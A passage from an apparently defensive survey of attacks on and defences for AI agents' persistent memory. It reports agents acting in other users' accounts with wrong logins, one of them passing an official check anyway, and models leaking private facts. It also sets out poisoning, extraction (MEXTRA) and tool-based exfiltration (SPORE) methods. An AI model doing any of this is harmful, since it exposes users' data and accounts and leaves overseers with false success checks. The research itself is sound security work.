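$$0.9\times 0.7^{4}\approx 0.22$$

With $\tau$ at 0.3, the chain breaks there and the false claim stops counting as untrusted. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 for chains of this length, but a lower threshold also connects more legitimate records to outside text that hardly influenced them.

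In a scripted simulation without a real model, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of attack, while MemLineage stopped all three. With a real model that the researchers had set up to obey tool output, attacks succeeded in all six banking cases under signatures alone and in none under MemLineage. Six cases is a small sample, and the simulated attacker didn't adapt to the defence.

#### Information-flow control

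MemLineage is a form of information-flow control, in which a program labels data and keeps the labels attached as the data moves. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), such methods are difficult to apply to language models because the models paraphrase and combine their inputs, so the program can't easily tell which labels the output should get. Labelling all of the output untrusted would prevent much useful work.

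*AgentKernel* (2026) compares two ways to assign trust labels to memory records. The first gives every record from a session the label of the session's least trusted source. This prevents an attacker from giving a record too high a label, but a single outside email would lower the label of everything the user said in that session. Zhan and colleagues' blanket label worked this way, and it blocked authorised and unauthorised actions equally. The second, which AgentKernel uses, labels each record by the passages that support it. An attacker may sometimes obscure which passages those are, so AgentKernel relies on separate limits on what the agent can execute as a backstop.

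CaMeL, from 2025, is the best-known design for agents in this family. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, one model plans the task while an isolated model processes untrusted text. The planning model refers to the results without reading them, and rules attached to the data determine where it may go, sometimes only after the user confirms. This can be too rigid when the next step depends on what the text contains. Jiang and colleagues cite AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks, on which the tested versions of CaMeL completed none.

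Labels that exist only while a program runs are lost when the session ends, but the agent's memory remains. In an example from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), an agent saves a financial forecast in one session and puts it in a report in the next. FIDES, a system that tracks labels during a task, can't connect the report to the original source. Saving the labels with the record solves this.

PerMIT applies the same separation to memory and trusts only what the user typed or confirmed. When the main model searches untrusted records, it gets back a handle, which it can pass on but can't read. A second model, which has no tools, reads the records. Before the main model can read a value or give it to a sensitive tool, a gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. The user, or a model acting as verifier, then accepts or refuses.

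Jiang and colleagues proved a guarantee about this design and checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Take two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, with the same starting point, user input and random choices but different untrusted content in memory. Then

$$\mathrm{DT}(\rho_1)=\mathrm{DT}(\rho_2)\implies \mathrm{Beh}_P(\rho_1)=\mathrm{Beh}_P(\rho_2)$$

$\mathrm{DT}$ is everything the gate displays and every decision made there, and $\mathrm{Beh}_P$ is everything the main model does. If $\mathrm{DT}$ is the same, $\mathrm{Beh}_P$ is the same, so an attacker can influence the assistant only through something that appears at the gate. On Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of dormant attacks planted in memory through tool results, no attack succeeded against this defence.

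All the remaining risk is at the gate, because PerMIT will let the assistant use the stranger's address if the user accepts it. An approval also covers the use of a value with a tool for any purpose. A user who approves an address to answer a supplier's question has also approved it for any later email, including one with invoices attached.

### At retrieval: trust scores, metadata and comparison

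Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1. The score combined a model's assessment with checks on generated code and a search for known poisoning phrases. It fell as the record aged, and retrieval skipped records scoring below a threshold. They tested this on a health-records agent with 101 poisoned queries.

With GPT-4o-mini, the system considered 23 candidate records and rejected them all, which kept out poisoned records but left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it considered 151 and accepted 82, each with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of those were poisoned. The scores were poorly calibrated, since only 28 of the 82 records (34%) were sound. Sunil and colleagues suggest calibrating the threshold, but no threshold could have separated the good records from the bad among those 82, because they all had the same score. The checks even used the dataset's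 correct answers, which an assistant wouldn't have in normal use.

If a system reduces trust with age, the record of the user's allergy from March would lose trust before the false record from June, although allergies rarely change. This approach suits facts that go out of date quickly, but the system would need to know which facts those are.

Deshmukh and Das's *MemShield* looks for attacks that involve several records. It first checks metadata to see whether the records came from the same writer, arrived in a burst or were written in the same context, and sends only borderline batches to a judge model. On two models where the judge found 31% and none of the attacks, the metadata check alone found at least 93%. Across 48 combinations of model, retriever and dataset, the full system raised the median detection rate from 30% to 100% and made 68% fewer calls to the judge. Its average false-alarm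 rate is guaranteed to be at most about 8.2%. But the stranger in the invoice example sends only one email, so there is no burst or overlap between writers to detect.

A-MemGuard looks for a consensus among the retrieved records or the reasoning they lead to, so it can reject a correct record that no other record supports. *MEMSAD* (2026), which presents a rival defence, adds that this comparison creates overhead on every query, and more of it as the search returns more records, while a check before a record is written happens only once. Torres and colleagues propose that a model judge each retrieved record separately for relevance and safety, taking its recorded origin into account. This could help with a lone false record if the origin survived consolidation.

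### Records that are harmful only in combination

An attacker can split a false claim across several records so that a check on any one of them would find little wrong. A stranger might send three emails over a month. The first mentions that the user has an outside accountant, the second that the accountant reviews invoices monthly, and the third gives the accountant's address. Together, the emails give the assistant a reason to forward the invoices.

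Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks in *MemPoison*, a benchmark with 1,227 cases that is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' attack of the same name. The benchmark also covers single harmful records and dormant ones, such as an instruction to copy an outside address on every end-of-month report. The table shows how often the planted content changed the answer, averaged over ten models.

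| Defence | Single record | Combined records | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Check for consistency before writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Favour reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Filter out unusual records | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| All three | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check stops most single-record attacks because the harm is visible when the record arrives. Favouring reliable sources does almost nothing against these attacks but works well against attacks that combine several records, probably because they fail if even one record is missing from the results. When all the records got past the write-time defences and appeared in the results, they caused the harmful answer 84% of the time.

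To show that the harm comes from the combination, Gao and colleagues removed retrieved records and compared the answers. Let $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ be the change in the answer when they remove record $i$ or record $j$, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the change when they remove both. The interaction is

$$\Omega_{ij}=\Delta_i+\Delta_j-\Delta_{ij}$$

If the attack needs both records, removing either one stops it. The three changes are then equal, and if each is 1, $\Omega$ is also 1. If the records act separately, their effects add up and $\Omega$ is 0. The measured average for the combined attacks was 0.18, so the records do interact, but much less than they would if the attacks needed both.

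With all three defences in use, accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed within one percentage point of the original 94.4%. However, about one in seven dormant attacks succeeded, even though the attackers had not adapted to the defences. Origin labels should help here, because all three emails about the accountant come from outside and none of them can authorise a payment instruction. Gao and colleagues' source-based defence only changes how records rank, so it doesn't test whether limiting what outside records can authorise would work.

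### What the defences cost

Most of an assistant's conversations involve no attack. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the side effects of defences in that situation, using Mem0 and 255 questions about five long conversations. One filter, which used a model to judge each retrieved record, dropped only 2.2% of the records. But ten records were retrieved for each question, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. In a sample of 50 dropped records, reviewers found a good reason for dropping two. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question.

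Accuracy didn't measurably change, with an estimated effect of +0.6 points and a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to +3.8. When the filter dropped a relevant record, other records usually contained the answer, and only three of the 26 relevant drops turned a right answer into a wrong one. The filter used 3% more tokens, and four defences together used 4.5% more. These effects are small, but an average over everyday questions is weak evidence about facts recorded only once, and some of those facts, such as an allergy, could be dangerous to lose. Bhowmik suggests showing the filter the question and the conversation that each record came from, which would take more tokens.

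The study can't show how many useful memories provenance checks would block, because its defence blocks only what didn't come from the user, and every turn in those conversations counted as the user's. An assistant that reads email would lose many more useful memories. The rule against forming memories from documents would also stop it from remembering an allergy mentioned in a doctor's letter. Pulipaka and colleagues found that prompt hardening didn't interfere when users directly asked the assistant to save something, but much of the value of memory comes from facts that users never ask it to save.

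Models that are cautious about unauthorised claims can also forget authorised ones. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini rarely gave a claim too much authority, mainly because they stored so little. They kept only 55% and 37%, respectively, of the claims made directly by the user. Crude filters can be even worse. In Gao and colleagues' benchmark, a standard perplexity filter cut accuracy on ordinary tasks from 94% to 61% and hardly reduced the attacks.

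Asking the user avoids discarding records but takes up the user's time. Kwon had the memory writer preserve hedges such as "probably", which reduced wrong grants of access from 45% to 10% but raised the share of requests the agent referred to a person from 35% to 70%. When told outright not to trust the record, the agent referred every request, even when the record was correct. When the agent could also check a reliable staff directory, the three models tested decided every case correctly without asking anyone.

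PerMIT also reduces the number of questions by letting users share approvals. Once enough people have confirmed the same record for the same tool, later users can rely on it without confirming it themselves. This suits shared knowledge, such as how to fix a common fault with a phone. The assistant still has to ask each user about personal records, such as where they want invoices sent, because nobody else can confirm them.

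## Access control: who may read a memory

A true record from the right source can still do harm if the assistant uses it in a reply to the wrong person. An assistant that works for one user may also exchange messages with that user's colleagues and suppliers, and a company's shared assistant has many users. In both cases, the assistant's memory holds facts that some of the people it talks to have no right to see.

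### How document search enforces permissions

A software company that runs document search for many customers can give each one a separate index, so that one customer's search never touches another's files, or it can keep a single index and filter the chunks by their files' permissions. OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. In its 2025 list for language-model applications, it recommends permission-aware vector stores (databases of embeddings) and strict partitions between groups of users.

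With a single index, the filter can run before or after the ranking. Suppose k is 5, and four of the five best matches for an employee's question are in a salary folder that the employee may not open. Filtering after the ranking leaves one passage, while filtering first returns the five best passages that the employee may read. A compromise is to rank more candidates, perhaps 20, then drop the forbidden ones and keep the best five of the rest. This returns fewer than five passages only when more than 15 of the 20 are forbidden.

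These methods also work for memory if every record belongs to exactly one user. MemLeak, a study by Lin and colleagues, traced leaks between users to a search over everyone's records at once. In its tests with synthetic users, using separate stores, filtering by owner, or checking the owner after the search could each block the leak.

*AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft design that keeps all users' records in one index and applies the access filter inside the vector search. Users can read their own private records and everyone's public ones. A model labels each record private or public, so users don't have to. On 672 simulated interactions from 93 users, the model chose the right label 96.0% of the time. The filter enforces these labels exactly, so a private fact mislabeled as public becomes visible to every user. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many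 of the errors were of this kind.

### Why file permissions fit conversations badly

A file usually has an owner who decides who may open it, and the search can apply the same permissions, but a conversation has several participants and nobody sets permissions on a remark. A two-label scheme such as AIM's can't describe something the user told only two colleagues. Tagging each record with the people it involves doesn't solve this either. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) points out that such a tag can't distinguish what a person discussed one-to-one from what they discussed in a group.

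Permissions also change during a conversation. A group chat may keep its name but have different members in June than in March. A user may write that a colleague is covering for them this week, which changes who should see their appointments even though no administrator has edited an access list.

Consolidation adds a further difficulty, because a summary of the user's week may draw on both a private chat and a group chat, so there is no single file from which it can inherit permissions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, states that a write to shared memory should keep or narrow its scope, and never silently widen it. This is hard to enforce afterwards. Liu's system included a knowledge graph with a summary for each person or thing, but the summaries didn't record which conversation each fact came from, so Liu had to withhold them from everyone except the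 assistant's owner.

### A separate store per user, or a permission graph

Giving each user a separate store prevents leaks between users without requiring the system to judge which records are safe to share. However, an assistant that works out how to fix a software fault for one user can't reuse the solution for another.

In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) measured how restricting access to memories affects task performance. They gave five synthetic users seven agents, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it, and tested the agents on tasks such as programming and editing spreadsheets. Compared with no memory, memory private to each pair of user and agent raised the pass rate by about 4 percentage points. Memory shared across all of a user's agents raised it by about 9 points, and their own design, which shares some records more widely, raised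 it by up to 16.

In that design, a person can read a record only if it is valid for them and discloses nothing private to them. The system splits each session into a reusable part and a protected part and gives each to a separate memory writer, so the writer that sees protected text can't create a shared record. To test this, the researchers planted private facts in the agents' working files. At most 0.02% of their probes found such a fact in a memory it shouldn't have reached. Preferences were harder to contain, and up to 4.8% of probes found one user's preference in another user's memory.

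Collaborative Memory, a 2025 design by Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, uses permission graphs that link users to the agents they may use, and has separate tiers for private and shared memory, as Johnson and colleagues describe it. Permissions can change over time, each stored fragment carries its provenance, and the system filters or redacts what a reader gets before building the prompt. According to Liu, the system treats the permission graph as authoritative, so someone else has to make sure the graph is correct. That is reasonable for a company that already keeps lists of who works on which project, but it would be tedious for a person whose assistant joins a new group chat every few days.

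### The audience rule

Liu instead takes the permissions from the conversation itself. When the system stores a record $F$, it also stores the audience $\mathrm{Aud}(F)$, the set of people who were present. At a later turn $C$ of some conversation, with the people $V(C)$ present, it lets $F$ into the model's context only if

$$V(C)\subseteq \mathrm{Aud}(F)$$

The assistant may read a memory only if everyone present now was in the audience when the memory was stored. The owner, the user the assistant works for, belongs to every audience and counts as present at every turn. The system gets the list of people from the email or chat service, so nothing written in a message can change it.

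Two properties follow directly from the rule. The first is confinement, which means that no record reaches anyone outside its audience. This holds because if the rule admits $F$, everyone in $V(C)$ is also in $\mathrm{Aud}(F)$.

The second concerns recall. Suppose everybody in conversation $C_1$ is also in conversation $C_2$. If the rule admits $F$ in $C_2$, then

$$V(C_1)\subseteq V(C_2)\subseteq \mathrm{Aud}(F)$$

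and it admits $F$ in $C_1$ too. Having fewer people present never hides a record. In a one-to-one chat with Bob, the assistant can therefore use everything it recorded while Bob was there, including in group chats and on other services. When the user is alone with it, the assistant can use everything.

If the system can't tell who is present, it assumes that anybody might be and admits only public records.

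Suppose the user runs a small firm, and the assistant takes part in chats with an accountant named Alice and a supplier named Bob. The table shows which records the assistant can use in each chat.

| Record | Audience | User alone | With Alice | With Bob | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The delivery moves to Friday | User, Alice, Bob | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user may replace Bob | User, Alice | Yes | Yes | No | No |
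| Bob offers a 5% discount | User, Bob | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Summary of the first two | User, Alice | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Summary of all three | User | Yes | No | No | No |

The last two rows follow a rule that Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, added a month later. Anyone who reads a summary learns something from each of its sources, so its audience is the intersection of theirs:

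$$\mathrm{Aud}(\text{summary})=\bigcap_{s}\mathrm{Aud}(s)$$

where $s$ ranges over the sources. A summary of many conversations soon has an audience of one. The system can avoid this by writing a separate summary for each audience, and if it doesn't know where a source came from, it writes no summary at all.

The rule also blocks some harmless uses. If Carol joins the group chat, the assistant can no longer mention that the delivery moves to Friday, because Carol wasn't present when it learned this. If Alice and Bob each hear the same news separately, the assistant has two records and can use neither in a chat with both of them. Liu accepts this overblocking because the alternative, having software infer from the content who already knows what, would sometimes produce wrong answers.

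The follow-up lets the user widen the audience of a particular record with an explicit grant. The system checks each authorised audience separately and doesn't combine them. If the user grants Alice access to the record of Bob's discount, the assistant can mention it in a chat with Alice, but not in a chat with both Alice and Bob, because neither {user, Bob} nor {user, Alice} contains all three people. A summary doesn't inherit its sources' grants, because it might outlast them.

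The rule helps only a little against the false invoice email. The record's audience is the user and the stranger, so it can't enter the context in a chat with Alice or Bob. But when the user is alone with the assistant, the only person present is in the audience, so the rule admits the record. Liu says that this property protects confidentiality but doesn't guarantee integrity. It limits who can see planted text, but the text can still mislead the user. The rule also doesn't control what the assistant does, so it wouldn't stop the invoices from going out.

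### Tests of the audience rule

The evidence for the rule is synthetic. The first paper reports that no forbidden fact entered the model's context in any of 79 generated scenarios, while the comparison system, by definition, admitted all of them. As Liu acknowledges, the absence of forbidden facts follows from how the rule works, so the scenarios mostly check that the software applies the rule correctly.

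The second paper uses 10,000 template-generated histories of conversations between several people. Two separate implementations of the rule built 200,000 contexts, and none contained a forbidden record. A search that ignored permissions put forbidden records into 82% of its contexts.

Recall is the more informative result, because a system that returned no memories would also leak none. The table gives recall as the average share of the needed evidence that appeared in the top five results.

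| Search | Evidence found |
|---|---|
| No permissions | 67.4% |
| Only the current session's memory | 74.0% |
| Rank 20 records, then filter | 97.2% |
| Audience rule applied before ranking | 97.2% |

Ignoring permissions made the search worse because forbidden records took up places in the results. On one kind of question, the search without permission checks found 97.4% of the evidence when memory held no similar facts about other people, but 61.6% when it held eight. With the audience rule, it found 97.4% in both cases. Filtering after the ranking did equally well, but the test had only eight distracting records, too few to fill a list of 20.

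Liu notes that filters can make approximate vector indexes miss good matches, but these tests used keyword search, so they didn't measure that effect. The guarantee also depends on correct identities. If the system mistakes one person's email address for another's, it will apply the rule to the wrong person.

Without permissions, only seven of nearly 10,000 answers confused one participant with another, so the model seldom gave a forbidden record as the answer, even though most contexts contained at least one. Under the rule there were no such answers, but seven was too few to confirm an improvement.

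### When access depends on a person's role

In a hospital, being present for a conversation is a poor test of who should know something. A pharmacist may need a patient's current medication list without having taken part in the conversation that changed it, but the audience rule would deny the pharmacist access unless someone granted it. A relative who was in the room may have no right to later results.

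*GateMem* (2026) is a benchmark for shared assistants. It has 91 long episodes set in medical care, offices, education and households, with an average of 13 people per episode. During an episode, people state facts, revise them and change who may know what, all in ordinary language. At 2,218 checkpoints, a person asks the assistant a question. The assistant receives the asker's identity and the access policy, but no indication of whether the question is a test. A typical medical policy lets a family member learn the time of an appointment but not the lab results.

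The score combines three measures:

$$\text{score}=U\,(1-A)\,(1-F)$$

$U$ is the share of legitimate questions that the assistant answers fully. $A$ is the share of improper requests that it handles wrongly, and $F$ is the share of attempts to recover deleted information that it handles wrongly. Because the score is a product, an assistant that either refuses everything or reveals everything gets zero.

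The table compares three methods using GPT-5.4. The first puts the whole episode in the prompt, the second is plain RAG, and the third adds the requester's identity and the access rules to the search.

| Setting | Measure | Whole history | Plain RAG | RAG with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Useful answers, $U$ | 91.4% | 64.8% | 37.1% |
| | Access violations, $A$ | 10.4% | 25.0% | 10.9% |
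| | Score | 80.1 | 44.7 | 31.8 |
| Office | Useful answers, $U$ | 89.6% | 74.0% | 76.0% |
| | Access violations, $A$ | 33.9% | 29.8% | 19.9% |
| | Score | 56.5 | 47.0 | 57.0 |
| Household | Useful answers, $U$ | 73.4% | 51.1% | 39.1% |
| | Access violations, $A$ | 16.8% | 19.0% | 14.7% |
| | Score | 54.0 | 36.9 | 28.7 |

In the medical episodes, adding the policy cut violations by more than half, but it also cut useful answers from 65% to 37%. In one example with a smaller model, the assistant wrongly told a pharmacist that they had no access to a medication list. The policy improved the overall score only in the office setting. Mem0 and A-MEM, which organise memory more elaborately, had no consistent advantage over plain RAG. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gave useful answers to 38% of the medical questions and violated access rules on 28% of the improper requests.

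Indirect questions caused more of the medical failures examined than blunt requests for forbidden information, which caused relatively few. For example, a relative might ask whether a chart is the dermatology one or the one about a sexually transmitted infection. If the assistant names either, it reveals what the chart is about, even if it shares no details.

The whole-history method does well partly because the histories are short. An episode averages 223 turns of about 24 tokens, or some 5,000 tokens, which any current model can read at once. A hospital's shared memory would be far larger. An assistant also fails the access measure if it says it has no memory of something when it should have refused, even if it leaks nothing. The policy method mainly makes the rules more visible to the model, so its violation rate is evidence against relying on a model to apply access rules, but is only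 weak evidence about a hard filter such as Liu's. The difficulty with a hard filter would be getting the permissions right, since many of them are stated only in the conversation.

### Another user's login

A forbidden record in the context doesn't always lead to harm. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied this with logins, where it is easy to check whether an agent has used the wrong one. They worked in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps with 99 users, and pooled 763 past logins in a single memory. They separated three events: another user's login reaches the prompt (exposure, $E$), the agent acts with it (behaviour, $B$), and the other user's account changes (state, $S$). In this environment the rates multiply:

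$$\Pr[S]=\Pr[E]\times\Pr[B\mid E]\times\Pr[S\mid B]$$

With five notes retrieved per task, the results included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. Across 54 combinations of search method, note style and number of results, the rate ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only separate stores for each user eliminated this exposure.

The agents rarely used another user's login. DeepSeek Flash did so in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in three of 60 when the notes read like facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 never did so in 30 runs with the second kind of note. The agents could also look up the right password through an official function, so they didn't need another user's.

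The researchers then built a stress test to find out when agents would make the mistake. They replaced the user's login for one app with another person's working login, left the rest of the memory accurate, and varied only how the memory presented the login. For each presentation, the table shows in how many of 35 runs the agent acted in the other person's account.

| How memory presents the login | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | gpt-oss-120b |
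|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the user's record, no owner | 31 | 31 | 28 | 33 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| The same, with an owner tag at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 28 |
| As a note on an earlier session, no owner | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| The same note, naming the owner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For DeepSeek with the record in the first row, exposure was certain, 31 of 35 runs misused the login, and 10 of those 31 changed the other person's account. About 29% of runs ($1\times 0.89\times 0.32$) therefore ended with a changed account. Across the models, the count ranged from 4 to 15 of the 35 runs. These counts understate the harm, because most misuse of email accounts was reading somebody's mail, which doesn't change the account.

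The last two rows differ only in whether each note names the login's owner. Across these runs and an earlier set of tasks, naming the owner cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. The researchers call this comparison exploratory because they made it their main hypothesis only after collecting the main data, but the effect is large and appeared again when they repeated the test. A tag at the end of the line worked much less reliably, perhaps because the models attend less to it than to a name in the sentence.

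The stress test is deliberately harsh. When the memory also contained the user's own login, misuse fell from 31 of 35 runs to one with DeepSeek and none with Sonnet. The test therefore shows how wording affects an agent in a bad situation, not how often that situation occurs.

Ordinary evaluation can miss an agent's use of somebody else's account. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check despite doing this. In one of those runs, it ignored an owner tag, bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card, and passed all nine tests.

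With accurate memories, naming owners slightly reduced the number of successful tasks, by three to five per model. When the memory wrongly listed the current user as the owner, much of the misuse returned. The system should therefore take the name from the authenticated session and not let a memory writer infer it from the text. So and colleagues treat owner names as a second layer behind access control. Names reduce how often an agent uses the wrong password, but the password is still in the wrong person's prompt, where somebody might deliberately extract it.

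### Mistakes that spread between users

Users of a shared assistant can also harm each other with information that isn't secret. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, give the example of a user who asks how many patients a clinic had last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The assistant stores the exchange. Another user later asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets the wrong number with no sign that the assistant used the first user's definition.

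They wrote 34 harmless conventions of this sort and tested them on a health-records agent with a shared memory and on a simulated Slack workspace where the assistant sees everyone's past messages. Some conventions redefine a term, some change how the agent processes data (for example, by rounding costs), and others change a procedure. In one Slack example, a user and the assistant agree that the main channel is for official announcements. When another user later asks the assistant to post a survey in the channel with the most members, it posts the survey in a different channel.

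The researchers also tried a defence in which a model rewrites each exchange before storing it, removing personal conventions and keeping what others might reuse. The table shows how often a convention spoiled a later user's task.

| Setting | No defence | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Health records, MIMIC-III | 60% | 41% |
| Health records, eICU (a second hospital database) | 71% | 33% |
| Slack | 57% | 6% |

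Rewriting worked in Slack because the conventions existed only as text, but the health-records agent also stores the program code it wrote for each question. The rewriter removed the sentence about rounding but left the rounding function in the code, and the agent then copied that code for the next user. On eICU without the defence, 98% of the failures were wrong answers and 2% were missing answers, so users would have had little reason to suspect an error.

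The rates apply to later tasks that the researchers chose because they were related to the convention and the agent completed them correctly without it. An average task would be at much lower risk. All the tests used GPT-4o, which is now old, and a newer model might more often recognize that a definition belonged to someone else.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) reports that labels, which helped with logins, did not always stop agents from applying one user's preferences to another. The agents received other users' preferences with each source named and with instructions not to let them override the current user's. Some still followed another user's naming convention in code or applied someone else's taste for hot drinks or business-class flights. Labels may have helped less here because a login clearly works for only one person, whereas another user's preference can look like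 a sensible default. Separate stores would stop these mistakes, but they would also prevent the agent from reusing the solutions that make shared memory worthwhile.

### One user's facts in the wrong setting

Even an assistant with a single user can disclose remembered facts to the wrong person, because it writes to other people on the user's behalf. If the user asks it to write to a landlord while nobody else is present, the audience rule admits every record. The landlord then reads whatever the assistant puts in the message.

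*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) tested this situation. It uses contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which the norms of a setting determine whether a flow of information is appropriate. For example, a patient's blood pressure belongs in a message to a doctor but not in one to a financial adviser, and the reverse is true of income. The benchmark has ten invented people, each with an average of 147 personal facts and about 45 tasks, such as applying for a loan. For each task, the model receives all the person's facts and writes a message, and another model checks which facts it revealed.

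| Model | Facts revealed where they shouldn't be | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The first column is a worst-case measure, which counts a fact if the model revealed it in even one unsuitable message across all the tasks and five attempts at each. This makes the percentages high, but it also fairly reflects what happens to long-term users, who can't take back a disclosure. With GPT-5, the figure was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40, and 25.1% when the researchers ran each task five times. The model revealed different facts each time it received the same prompt.

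GPT-4o revealed the least but also left out the most information that the recipient needed. Instructions to respect privacy didn't solve this, because the models tended to share either everything or nothing. They could usually tell which area of life was relevant, such as finance, but not which details within it were relevant.

GPT-5 labeled what was appropriate by imitating people with different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the cases where all the imitated people agreed. This excluded disputed cases, which may be harder. The models date from 2025 or earlier and received every fact at once, whereas a memory system that retrieved only a few relevant records would give them less to leak. But retrieval is unlikely to remove the problem. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues tested agents on office work with material from dense retrieval and found violation rates from 15.8%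 to 50.9%. Developers can also unintentionally make the problem worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful made it less able to judge which memories to keep out of a message.

A developer could extend the audience rule by counting the recipient of a message as present. The assistant would then keep the user's medical history out of a loan application, because the loan officer wasn't there when the user mentioned it. But the rule would also exclude the user's income, which the application needs, if the user mentioned it when the loan officer wasn't there. The user would have to give the loan officer access to the income record, and the assistant would have to show the user which facts it planned to include before sending anything.

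## Extracting stored conversations and inferring what they contain

Access rules determine which records may enter the model's context, but they don't control what the assistant does with those records or protect copies elsewhere, such as a record's embedding. An attacker can exploit these gaps even when every permission check works correctly. Extraction obtains the stored text, membership inference reveals whether memory contains a particular fact, and embedding inversion reconstructs a text from its embedding.

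| Method | What the attacker needs | Why permission checks may not stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A way to send text to an assistant that searches the memory, as a user or through a tool | The assistant may read the records, and then passes them on |
| Membership inference | A guess at the fact, and replies from an assistant that uses the memory | The replies can give the fact away without quoting a record |
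| Embedding inversion | A copy of the embeddings, and usually access to the model that made them | The attacker doesn't use the assistant's search at all |

### Asking an agent to repeat its memory

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) introduced MEXTRA, an attack in which someone who can only send ordinary queries tries to make an agent output other users' past requests. The researchers tested it on two GPT-4o agents. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about health records, and RAP shops online by searching and clicking. Each agent had 200 past requests in memory. For every new request, EHRAgent retrieved the four most similar past requests as examples, and RAP retrieved three.

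In earlier attacks on document RAG, the attacker asked the model to repeat its whole context. When the researchers tried this on EHRAgent, it summarised its instructions, because an agent's prompt also describes its tools and databases. In MEXTRA, the attacker therefore asks specifically for the past requests, in a form the agent can produce. RAP, for example, can't write free text, but it can type the requests into the shop's search box.

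With 30 prompts, MEXTRA extracted 50 of the 200 requests stored in EHRAgent and 26 from RAP. More than 80% of the prompts made the agent output everything it had retrieved, so the main limit was that different prompts retrieved some of the same records. The 30 prompts could have retrieved up to 120 different records from EHRAgent but retrieved only 55.

The researchers then varied the size of the memory and the similarity measure. One measure, edit distance, counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another. The table gives the number of requests extracted with 30 prompts.

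| Agent and similarity measure | 50 in memory | 200 in memory | 500 in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, edit distance | 31 | 50 | 59 |
| EHRAgent, cosine | 14 | 20 | 24 |
| RAP, edit distance | 23 | 46 | 63 |
| RAP, cosine | 18 | 26 | 34 |

More records were extracted in total from a larger memory, which supports the researchers' conclusion that it is riskier. But the share extracted from EHRAgent with edit distance fell from 62% to 12%, so any one record was less likely to be extracted from the larger memory with the same number of prompts.

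Retrieval by cosine similarity leaked less, probably because the prompts had similar meanings and so retrieved the same records. An attacker who knows this can add a different topic to each prompt. With 50 prompts, that raised the number of records RAP retrieved from 35 to 84, although RAP didn't output all of them. Retrieving more records per query also increased the leak from both agents, but RAP had trouble outputting every record when it retrieved four or more.

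As in document RAG, each query exposes at most k items, so an attacker has to vary the queries to cover the store. The harm differs because records about one person add up to a profile. A list of someone's questions to a health assistant may reveal a diagnosis that no single question states.

Both agents kept one memory for all users, and the researchers acknowledge that separate stores would limit the attack.

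### A malicious tool in the user's own session

*Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works even when each user's memories are kept in a separate store. Many assistants search memory automatically whenever new text arrives, including a tool's response. If a weather tool returns text about diabetes, the assistant may retrieve the user's health records. If it then includes them in its next call to the tool, the tool's owner receives them. Isolation between users doesn't prevent this, because the user's own assistant retrieves the records.

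A tool response that combines a topic with an instruction to send records makes a poor search query, because the instruction shifts the embedding away from the topic. The SPORE attack sends the instruction once and relies on it staying in the conversation. Later tool responses contain only topics, which SPORE picks to be far from the parts of memory it has already seen. Agent frameworks typically allow only 5 to 20 tool calls per request, so SPORE can also plant an instruction that makes the assistant call the tool again later.

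Gao and colleagues tested SPORE on an agent running on GPT-5-mini, with 200 records taken from medical conversations.

| Scenario | What the user does | Records extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use of the tool | Makes 200 requests that call it | 80.0% |
| Occasional use, with the conversation continuing | Makes 1, 5 or 20 such requests, followed by unrelated questions | 14.0%, 25.0% or 47.0% |
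| One use, followed by new conversations | Makes one such request, then asks 200 routine questions | 76.5% |

The last scenario is meant to be the hardest for the attacker, yet its result is close to that of the first. The scenarios don't give the attacker equal opportunities. The 200 routine questions were similar in meaning to the planted instruction's cover text, so searches kept returning the instruction. With less similar questions, the rate was 42.0%. The abstract's "unlimited triggers" refers to the 200 requests in the first scenario.

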